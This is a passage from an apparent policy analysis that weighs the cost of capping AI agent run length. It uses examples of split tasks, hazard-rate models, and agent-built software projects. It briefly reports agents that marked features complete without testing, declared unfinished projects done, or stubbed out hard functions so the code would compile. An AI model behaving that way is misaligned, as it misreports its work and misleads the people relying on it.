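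None of this suggests that AI will switch suddenly from tool to worker. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that AI improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of abrupt jumps in a few. If this continues, agents will take over more and more parts of most jobs before they can do any one job completely, and much of the revenue will come in before that point.

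### Whether the agent has to persist

Even if agents eventually do whole jobs, any one agent may not have to keep running. Employers value long-serving employees partly for what they know and partly because finding and training a replacement takes months. A company can replace an agent in seconds if the new one can get the same knowledge from the company's files.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in business professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a lasting job that could be done in separate runs. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments and wrote the first issues of a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. The business might last for years, but a new agent could write each issue using the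 same public sources, plus a subscriber list and the previous issue. Either Mollick or a monthly run could check whether customers had stopped renewing.

The inference is stronger for knowledge that nobody can write down well. If an editor's taste comes only from months of correction, a new agent with a page of notes won't have it. But the employer then needs a model that has learned from such corrections, which doesn't have to run continuously. A company could retrain a model each night on the day's corrections and run it for ten minutes at a time. A state cap would prevent this, but a time cap wouldn't affect it.

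The dispute between Patel and Amodei therefore matters less to the cost of a state cap than it seems to. If Amodei is right that written records can replace most experience, new agents can read those records too, and a cap that allowed notes would leave most of this revenue intact, though it would cost more if the records had to be complete transcripts. If Patel is right, models need to learn on the job but won't do it well until about 2032, so forecasts for 2030 shouldn't include much revenue from drop-in workers. A cap becomes expensive if continual learning arrives by 2028, as the *AI 2027* co-author expects, and notes prove an inadequate substitute. Nobody can rule this out, and a regulator who thought it likely would have to give the cost of a cap much more weight.

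### An accountant's month-end close

Accounting shows how the duties within one job can differ. At the end of each month, a company's accountant spends perhaps a week on the close, which involves checking that the records are complete, correcting them and reporting the result. An accountant who has done the close for five years is much faster than a new one, so this duty seems suited to a persistent agent.

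| Duty | What helps from earlier months | Whether one agent has to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Match payments to invoices | A list of customers who pay under another name | No |
| Estimate costs that suppliers haven't billed | Which suppliers bill late, and how much | No |
| Chase missing receipts | Little beyond the emails | No, most of the time is waiting |
| Explain an unusual result | Past explanations, knowledge of the business | No, if the records are good |
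| Trace an error that changes with each correction | Usually little | Probably, for a few hours |
| Write the finance director's summary | Her preferences | No, but it has to learn them |

Suppose a supplier bills $30,000 for software at the end of each quarter. The January accounts should include $10,000 of this even though no invoice exists yet. A new agent that looks only at invoices would leave it out and overstate the month's profit by $10,000. An experienced accountant remembers to include it, but a one-line note to the agent would work just as well.

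Notes work unusually well for accounting because auditors expect written support for the figures. The knowledge in the last row of the table is harder to write down. The finance director may want a long explanation when travel costs rise and none when electricity costs do, for reasons she has never stated. An agent could infer some of this from a year of her comments on earlier summaries. If it can't, the company needs either continual learning for that duty or a person to spend half an hour editing the summary.

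Current models would struggle with the close because they aren't accurate enough. On a test about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK. Accountants need to be right far more often than that, and running the same agent for another month wouldn't obviously help. Patel's example of doing a small company's taxes doesn't obviously need a long-running agent either. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI system could do them from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week. Much of that week would go on finding receipts and waiting for email replies, and an agent can stop while it waits.

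Tracing an error is the only duty in the table that clearly benefits from an unbroken run. Suppose the bank balance and the company's records differ by $4,317. The agent removes a duplicate payment, which exposes a wrong exchange rate. Correcting the rate creates a new difference in another account. As in debugging, a short note on what the agent has tried may omit a detail that later matters. But few such searches should take an agent more than eight hours, and the accountant would probably want to know about any that did.

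## Testing whether short runs can do a long task

If agents could do every long task in a series of short runs, a limit on how long agents can run would reduce projected revenue very little. Engineers already split many long tasks this way, usually because it gives better results than one long run. How well splitting works depends largely on whether someone can check each piece before the next agent builds on it.

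### Four ways to split a task

The simplest method is to keep a progress file. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. According to the conference website AI Engineer (2026), one agent sets up the project by turning a vague request into a list of features, a progress file, a setup script and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code. Each later agent starts with an empty context, reads these files, adds to the program and updates the record for the next agent.

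A third party's notes on Anthropic's post, which share its title, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, list several ways agents failed before Anthropic settled on this method. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. Later agents saw that part of the program existed and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

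Another method is to continue from the summary that a model writes when its context fills up. Unlike a progress file, which follows the structure of the project, the summary contains whatever the model selects from a long exchange, so it can easily omit the reason for a decision. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added resets that gave it an empty context. Anthropic now uses these resets as an example of a workaround that can become outdated as models improve.

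On larger projects, some agents can plan the work while others carry it out. Cursor arrived at this design after simpler ones failed, as Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Cursor first gave all agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and many held the lock too long, so twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Removing the locks helped, but with no agent in charge, the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes.

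Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. Planners study the code and create tasks, and each worker finishes one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, another agent judges whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh.

### A million steps without an error

The most extreme method gives each agent a single step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, with a third peg available. The player can move only one disc at a time and can never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that attempt the whole puzzle alone start failing at about six discs.

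For each move, the MAKER system gives a new agent the overall strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move. The agent returns the next move and the new positions. MAKER discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. It keeps running new agents until one answer has been returned three more times than any other.

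If each agent is right with probability p and the winning answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance of choosing the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

in the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an agent working without votes has almost no chance of getting through a million moves. A lead of two votes raises the chance of a perfect solution to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Using a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, MAKER solved the puzzle without a single error.

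Voting becomes much less efficient when each agent does more steps, because two agents have to agree on the whole sequence. If each agent does m steps and gets each one right with probability p, the cost of the task is proportional to 1/p^(m − 1). When p is 99%, the task costs about 2.7 times as much with 100 steps per agent as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The next agent needs to know only the positions of the discs, and it's easy to check whether two agents have chosen the same move. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. In most real work, much of the difficulty is in finding a strategy and dividing up the job. Two good fixes for a software bug will also rarely match word for word, although another model could check whether they are equivalent.

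Votes are also less useful when agents tend to make the same mistake. One move in the puzzle took 18 rounds of voting, far more than random errors would explain. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted made these shared mistakes rarer. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly a tenth of the time.

### How checks change the odds

The same reasoning applies to longer pieces of work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element. If the agent's half-life is h, which is the same as its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length T is

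2^(−T/h)

so doubling the length squares the chance of success.

If an agent has a half-life of 16 hours, roughly the 50% horizon that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, one run at a 64-hour task succeeds 2^(−4) = 6.25% of the time. A customer therefore needs 16 attempts on average, or 1,024 agent-hours per success if failed attempts run to the end. Splitting the task into eight 8-hour segments gives each segment a 71% chance of success. If a check catches every failure and an agent redoes only the failed segment, each segment takes 1.41 attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 91 agent-hours.

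These hours are human working time. An agent working at four times human speed would finish the 64-hour task in 16 hours, so an eight-hour time cap would force only one hand-off, though customers could check more often.

The saving comes entirely from the checks. Without them, the chance that all eight segments succeed is 0.71^8, the same 6.25% as before, and the customer still needs 1,024 hours per success. If the single run stopped the moment it failed, it would need about 346 hours per success, compared with 76 for segments that also stopped immediately. But something would have to detect the failure, which is another form of checking.

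Most checks miss some failures. In the table below, each check accepts all good segments but catches only some of the bad ones. The last column assumes that the customer eventually discovers a bad result and restarts the whole task.

| Failures each check catches | Hours to finish eight segments | Chance the result is sound | Hours per sound result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 6% | 1,024 |
| 50% | 75 | 22% | 338 |
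| 90% | 87 | 72% | 120 |
| 99% | 90 | 97% | 93 |
| All | 91 | 100% | 91 |

A check that catches half of the failures removes two-thirds of the wasted work, but the finished product is still unsound almost four times out of five. False alarms do much less harm. A check that caught every failure but also rejected a fifth of the good segments would raise the total from 91 hours to 113. People can do some of the checking, but their time also costs money.

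Very short segments can make the task take longer, because each new agent first has to read up on the work so far. If this reading takes the equivalent of an hour and carries the same risk of failure as other work, the task needs 106 hours with 8-hour segments, 99 with 4-hour segments and 140 with 1-hour segments.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but an agent often fails at the same task every time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts differed only by chance. If each segment had a 10% chance of being beyond the agent, a project with eight segments would have a 57% chance of containing at least one that the agent could not finish however often it retried. A single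 long run would get stuck on the same segment, so this lowers the value of agents in general more than it favours long runs.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon. This was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with a measured 15 minutes. It was badly wrong for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes.

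Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(T/h)^k). The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. This convinced Ord, who withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He put k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. He was puzzled that the estimate for Opus 4.5 was close to those for other agents, because a lower k would have explained the large gap between its two horizons.

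If failure becomes less likely as a run goes on, a cap has another drawback, because each new agent would start again in the riskiest part of the work.

Zhao argues that METR's curves can't show this. Suppose some tasks are easy and others hard, each with its own constant failure rate. Among the longest tasks, nearly all the successes will be on easy ones, so the average failure rate will seem to fall with length even though no single task's rate does. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

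To get around the problem, Zhao looked at how often two runs of the same task both succeeded, which helps show how much the tasks differ. Zhao found no evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising rate, as would happen if early mistakes made later ones more likely.

The evidence for a rise is fragile, however. In METR's newer data, the rise appeared for nine of the ten most capable models, but for none of them once Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the first hour of a long task behaves like a one-hour task. METR's data can't confirm either assumption.

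The next table compares the three possibilities for the 64-hour task. The value of 2 for a rising rate is close to Zhao's typical estimate for the most capable models in the newer data.

| Failure rate during a task | One run succeeds | Eight unchecked runs succeed | Hours per success, one run | Hours per success, eight checked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 20% | 3% | 315 | 101 |
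| Constant (k = 1) | 6% | 6% | 1,024 | 91 |
| Rises (k = 2) | 0.002% | 25% | 4.2 million | 76 |

Splitting a task without checks could help a lot or do serious harm, depending on which possibility is right. With good checks, the eight short runs need between 76 and 101 hours and beat the single run in every case, so the argument for using them doesn't depend on settling the dispute.

We can't learn much from METR's data about the reliability of very short runs. Hamilton objects that METR's curve predicts almost no failures on easy tasks, while real systems always make some random errors. Ord points out that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. A small difference in the failure rate could matter to someone who splits a task into many short runs and doesn't check each one. If ten-minute runs failed 1% of the time, there would be only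 a 2% chance that all 384 runs needed for 64 hours of work would succeed.

### Three large software projects

These calculations treat a long task as a series of separate pieces. In real software, a change to one piece often breaks another, so large projects are a harder test. Three such projects have published accounts: Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, and one by Lin. Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) gives the peak number of agents for Cursor's browser.

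| | Bun port | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Anthropic | Cursor |
| Duration | 11 days | 2 weeks | About a week |
| Agents at once | Up to 64 | 16 | Hundreds, about 2,000 at the peak |
| Runs | Unpublished (6,778 commits) | Nearly 2,000 sessions | Unpublished |
| API cost | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 | Unpublished |
| Code written | Over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines |
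| Defects | 19 known regressions, since fixed | Missing parts, slow output | Only partly working |

Both companies sell coding agents and chose which projects to write about. Their cases show that short runs can finish very large jobs. Neither company repeated a project as one unbroken run under the same conditions, so we can't tell from these cases how much better or worse a long run would have been.

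Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Sumner, has worked at Anthropic since it bought Bun in December 2025. Bun kept having memory leaks and crashes, so he wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many such errors before a program runs. He spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, scripts distributed the remaining work.

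Each piece went to one agent, two others reviewed the result, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One found a passage that compiled and looked plausible but would free the same memory twice. Starting with an empty context helped here, because the reviewer hadn't already accepted the first agent's assumptions.

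The project had several false starts. Within two minutes of the full launch, agents were undoing each other's work with Git commands. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He corrected the instructions each time instead of repairing the code by hand. The first complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and scripts divided them among 64 agents.

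Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, then determined when the port was ready. The new version is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, but it fixed 128 bugs from the old one. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found convincing signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code.

Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year, though he monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. If all 64 agents had worked nonstop, each commit would have taken about 2.5 hours of agent time on average. Split evenly among an author, two reviewers and an agent applying corrections, that is less than 40 minutes each. This is a rough guide, since one group of agents could make several commits, but it suggests that most runs were far shorter than eight hours.

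The compiler project had much less supervision. A C compiler turns programs written in C into instructions for a processor. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote a loop that started a new Claude Opus 4.6 session in a clean environment whenever the previous one ended. No planner directed the agents. They claimed tasks by creating small text files, kept notes on progress and often recorded failed approaches. Sixteen agents working for two weeks could have spent at most 5,376 hours in total, so the average session lasted at most 2.7 hours. It cost about $10.

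The finished compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most test suites. But it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its assembler and linker were still unreliable. The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisation is switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, because new features kept breaking old ones. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

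The browser is the weakest of the three results. A single agent had already failed to build it because the job was too large, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of a later Cursor post. Cursor's planners and workers got much further, but Truell, Cursor's chief executive, claimed only that the browser "kind of works" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Some outside programmers couldn't compile the published code. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the agents' work as "almost entirely runnable" and adds that Cursor never intended the browser for outside use.

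Cursor also used its system to move its own code from one web framework to another. The job took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed automated tests, but Lin thought it still needed careful review.

Of the three projects, those with better checks seem to have produced better results. Bun had an extensive test suite and an original program to compare with. The compiler had good tests for correct output but competed poorly on speed, where passing a test isn't enough. Cursor accepted a low but steady rate of errors in the browser so that checks wouldn't slow the agents down. The projects also differed in their models, difficulty and human supervision, so checks probably don't explain all of the difference.

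### Work that resists division

The compiler agents could easily split up hundreds of failing tests, because each could work on a different one. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so the extra agents contributed nothing.

Carlini solved the problem by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the selected files. If it didn't, the agents could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and needed more tests.

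This clever way to divide the work required a compiler that already did the job correctly. A team building something new usually has no such reference. Someone also had to invent the method, in this case a person.

Research is harder to divide into short runs because it's difficult to tell whether an early decision was good. In the six-day research projects described earlier, neither extra time nor criticism from AI reviewers got the agents to return to better ideas. Such reviews belong near the top of the table of imperfect checks, where most of the finished work is unsound.

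Long runs should have the greatest advantage over short ones in work that an agent can complete but that has no good intermediate checks and depends on details that are hard to write down. Tracing an error through a tangled system may be an example. There is little public evidence on how common such work is. Even Cursor, which wants its agents to work for weeks, gives them periodic fresh starts because they drift from the goal or fixate on one approach.

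Better models could change this. Lin found GPT-5.2 much better at extended work than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. If newer models can stay on task for days, customers will have less reason to break up their runs, and a cap that forces them to will cost more than it would today.

### Whether linked runs are one agent

A regulator who limits run length to prevent unified agents has to decide whether a chain of linked runs counts as a unified agent, and there are reasonable arguments for either answer.

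The case against treating successive sessions as one continuing agent is that notes only pass on information. In Anthropic's comparison, an engineer who reads the notes from the previous shift doesn't become the previous engineer. Another company's model could use the same notes. In the compiler project, sixteen agents shared one set of files and a new session could take up any task, so it would be arbitrary to call a session the continuation of one earlier session and not another. If each session had a point of view at all, it plausibly ended when the software discarded the context.

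One argument for counting successive sessions as one agent is that the reasoning against it would also split up a single run, which is itself a chain of model calls joined by text. If that text is enough to make a thousand calls into one agent, it's hard to explain why text in a progress file could never do the same for sessions. Successive sessions also have more in common than two engineers do, since they use the same weights and so have the same skills and tendencies. Some philosophers think a person continues to exist through overlapping memories and intentions, and a detailed enough record might provide something similar.

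The definition of a run used for a cap doesn't settle whether two runs are the same agent, because a summary within one run and a progress file between two runs could contain the same words. The definition works for measuring run length, but it would be a strange way to tell one mind from two. It seems more sensible to treat continuity as a matter of degree. An agent that inherits its predecessor's whole reasoning is a much better candidate for being the same agent than one that inherits a list of unfinished tasks.

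A time cap does little to interrupt that inheritance. It forces one hand-off in the 64-hour task, at which a person could glance at the work and type "continue". The software would then reload the saved context and the agent's private memory, preserving the goal, the history and the reasons for earlier decisions, whereas a state cap would forbid carrying most of this over.

| What the next run receives | Eight-hour time cap | State cap that allows readable notes and finished work | Case for one continuing agent |
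|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed by the agent's experience | Allowed | Forbidden | Strong, especially with its memories |
| Saved context and private memory | Allowed | Forbidden | Strong |
| A detailed summary of its reasoning | Allowed | Depends on length and content | Moderate |
| A task list and page of conventions | Allowed | Allowed | Weak |
| Finished code or the position of the discs | Allowed | Allowed | Very weak |

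MAKER is at the opposite extreme. Each agent chooses one move, passes on the new position and stops, though working through a million moves might take days. MAKER would satisfy even a state cap that allowed only finished work.

Under the strictest state cap, the compiler agents could pass on their code but not their progress files or notes on failed approaches, so later sessions would probably repeat some of those failures. A cap that allowed readable notes would have left the project almost unchanged. To estimate how much a state cap would hinder other work, someone would have to give agents the same project with saved contexts, with notes, and with finished work only. None of the three projects included such a comparison.

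## Counting the human work that a cap would add

Long tasks done in short runs need regular checks. If a law required a person to do the checks, customers would pay for the person's time as well as for the agent, and some tasks might no longer be worth the price.

### What a hand-off takes

Suppose an agent has worked on a company's billing migration for eight hours and reached its time limit. The engineer who takes over reads its summary and the main changes to the code. She runs the tests and tries a few invoices to look for errors. She has spent the day on other work, so she also has to recall what the agent was trying to do and why. Then she writes the next instruction.

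A job of T agent-hours under a cap of H hours needs

ceil(T/H) − 1

extra hand-offs, where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. The formula subtracts one because somebody would inspect the finished job even without a cap. The table applies it to a job of 40 agent-hours that starts at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Each hand-off takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and she works from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m.

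| | No cap | 8-hour cap | 1-hour cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| Extra hand-offs | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Extra human time | 0 | 2 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Cost of that time | $0 | $200 | $1,950 |
| Job finished | Wednesday, 1 a.m. | Wednesday, 5:30 p.m. | The following Tuesday |

Even the two hours of human work under the eight-hour cap cost more than the agent's tokens, which would come to about $160 at the price of the hundred-step run in the billing section. But the customer is comparing the job with the work it replaces. At four times human speed, 40 agent-hours replace 160 hours of an engineer's work, worth $16,000. The one-hour cap adds back 12% of those hours and the eight-hour cap about 1%, so few customers would abandon the job because of the hand-offs alone. A delay of nearly a week could matter more to them.

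A flat half-hour per hand-off probably exaggerates the work that the one-hour cap adds, because one hour of the agent's work takes less time to read than eight. If each hand-off instead takes 10 minutes plus 2.5 minutes per agent-hour, it still takes half an hour after an eight-hour run. If the engineer would have read all the work at the end anyway, the cap moves that reading earlier and adds only 10 minutes per hand-off. The total added is then 40 minutes under the eight-hour cap and 6.5 hours under the one-hour cap.

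The count is also correct only if nobody would have stepped in before the end without the cap. If the engineer would have, the formula applies separately to each stretch between her interventions. One intervention after 16 hours reduces the extra hand-offs under the eight-hour cap from four to three. If she would have stepped in at least every eight hours, the cap adds none.

### Letting agents do some of the checking

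Unless the law requires a person to review each hand-off, agents can review them very cheaply. At Opus 5.5 prices, a 20-step review costs about 48 cents, so 39 reviews would cost about $19. If the reviewing agent passed one hand-off in five to the engineer, she would handle about eight, and her 19.5 hours of work would fall to about four. That saving depends on the agent catching most errors.

*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) is a developer's log of a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of his iPhone app in 14.6 hours. One session acted as manager and wrote no code. For each feature, it started a new agent to build it, approved that agent's plan and had two other agents, one running on Claude and one on GPT, review the result. The manager merged the feature after the building agent had fixed the problems the reviewers found.

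The average feature took 80 minutes, so an eight-hour cap would have affected only the manager agent, which would have needed one hand-off in the middle of the night. A new manager agent could presumably have taken over from a list of finished features. The model was working for only 26% of the night and spent the rest waiting, including for tests and builds. This example covers one night's work on a small app, and Blahunka had no boss waiting to approve the result.

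### Why joining steps saves checks

Every check costs time, so a company has a reason to let an agent do several steps before anyone looks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built an economic model of this choice. (Demirer also co-wrote the study of GitHub programmers described earlier.)

In the model, a job is a fixed sequence of steps, and the company needs all of them. A person can do a step by hand. Alternatively, AI attempts the step and a person instructs it and checks the result, repeating this until an attempt succeeds. AI can also do several consecutive steps as a chain, in which case the person checks only the last one. A failure at any step spoils the attempt, so the expected human time for a chain is

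t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time to instruct the AI and check the last step once, and each q is the AI's chance of success at one step. Lengthening the chain adds no checks but makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. The times have no units, but minutes will do.

| Step | Done by hand | One AI attempt, with check | AI success rate | Cheapest on its own |
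|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

If the company chooses the method that minimizes human time on each step separately, the job takes 35.4 minutes of human time. Having AI run the steps as a single chain takes 15.6 minutes, even though only about a quarter of attempts succeed, so the chain needs nearly four on average. AI does the second step, despite doing it badly, because stopping to let a person do it would require separate human time for the first step.

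Based on the same numbers, the time a compulsory check would add depends almost entirely on where it falls. After step 1, the worst point, the best remaining arrangement takes 35.4 minutes, more than twice as long as with no compulsory check. A check after step 2 raises the total only to 16.7 minutes, because the result of step 2 takes 3.5 minutes to check, while the result of step 1 takes 25.

A single step that AI often fails at can also keep a chain from forming. Adding a step with a 30% success rate more than triples a chain's expected checking time, which often isn't worth it. In another example from the paper, AI succeeds 70% of the time at two easy steps and 30% of the time at two hard ones. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the option that takes the least human time is for a person to do all four, in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI does both with one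 check and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. A cap would add no human work to the alternating job, since there is no chain to break.

The model makes some assumptions that favour long chains. It assumes that AI attempts are free, whereas a customer who pays by the token would pay for all four attempts at the three-step job. It also assumes that failures are independent, so retrying always works eventually, but METR's repeated runs of a task usually all succeed or all fail. Finally, it assumes that checking the last step reveals any earlier mistake and takes the same time however long the chain is. Demirer and colleagues note that the argument still holds if checking time grows with length, as long as each extra step adds less time than doing that step separately would take.

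Their data fits the theory reasonably well. They combined estimates of what AI can do in each occupation with Anthropic's records of what people use it for, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. The steps that AI performs appear in unbroken blocks far more often than they would by chance, and AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring ones. Relying on a language model for the order is an obvious weakness, but the pattern also appears in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves.

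The model also covers hand-offs between workers, and the same logic should apply when an agent hands work to a person. A hand-off takes less work at a natural break, such as a finished design, than in the middle of a task, when the next worker has to reconstruct the context. A time cap may fall mid-task, but customers can stop the agent at the last natural break before the cap. If breaks come every three hours, the agent stops after six hours instead of eight, and the 40-hour job needs six hand-offs instead of four. But if each hand-off then takes 15 minutes instead of 30, the total falls from two hours to 1.5.

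The cost of a cap could rise suddenly as models improve. In a two-step version of the example, chaining becomes worthwhile, and the company reorganises the work, only when AI quality reaches about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cap might therefore cost a customer nothing with the current model but break a valuable chain when the next one arrives.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Anthropic has studied its own staff, who run far more agents than they can follow. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The Anthropic study draws on employment records, usage logs, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews.

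Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* says the researchers assumed that employees work 40 hours a week. For agents, they added up the running time of every agent and subagent, including time spent using tools but leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. Ten subagents running side by side for an hour count as ten hours, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents do six times as much useful work.

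The six-to-one ratio gives some idea of how much people delegate at once. Over a 40-hour week, it comes to 240 agent-hours for each employee. Someone who gave a new instruction every five minutes that week would give 480 instructions, so each would have to start an average of half an hour of agent work. That is far more than the 105 seconds estimated earlier for a typical Claude Code run at the start of the year, but it would still fit under a one-hour cap, especially if subagents shared the work.

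Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in employees' interactive sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. But Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that they never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Unlike an idle employee, who still draws a salary, an idle agent uses no tokens. The waiting takes up the customer's time, and the AI company may lose sales.

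The study also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, assuming 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives weekly totals of 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers don't read it all. They also have little reason to, since much of it must be intermediate work that nobody needs once the job is done.

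By the same method, a half-hour hand-off would leave time to read only a small part of an agent's output. The agent in the hundred-step example writes 50,000 tokens an hour, which would take a person 2.5 hours to read. After an eight-hour run, a person with half an hour could read 2.5% of the output. They would have to rely on tests, summaries and other agents to check the rest.

Anthropic's employees are already building such tools. The share of their interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", such as monitoring agents, rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein mentions one agent that sorts requests from other agents. Sorting helps because, as one engineer complained, agents ask for trivial help as insistently as for help with an emergency.

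Output has risen substantially despite this waiting. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits per engineer rose about fivefold, contracts processed per legal employee about threefold, and invoices per accounts employee by 40%. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who didn't, and found that the adopters' output rose sharply. However, the engineers chose when to adopt, and those with ambitious projects may have done so first.

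Anthropic was studying itself, and it sells Claude. Its staff are also under unusual pressure to use Claude, and the researchers accept that the company isn't typical. The nearest thing to a comparison is Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which is based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses there often involved reorganising people's roles, but three of the same researchers wrote the paper, so it offers little independent support. If the finding is right, customers could also reorganise around a cap, for example by planning work so that runs end when the right person is free.

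### What companies do when reviews pile up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers 802 developers and a company that imposed a "2x mandate", presumably an order to double output. As AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, their number rose to 3.1 times the early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The company coped mostly by letting more work skip human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number without human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The number that people reviewed also more than doubled.

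The reviews that remained also took longer. Once a person had started reviewing, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, even after adjusting for size. They were just as likely to be accepted. Handing an agent's code to a person for review may therefore take somewhat longer than a hand-off between two people.

Open-source projects show a similar decline in checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. For people running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Those people were already less careful in early 2024, before agents were common, when only about half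 of their changes had a review. The gap between AI and other changes also disappears if each contributor counts equally, so a few very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review.

### Whether people are the bottleneck

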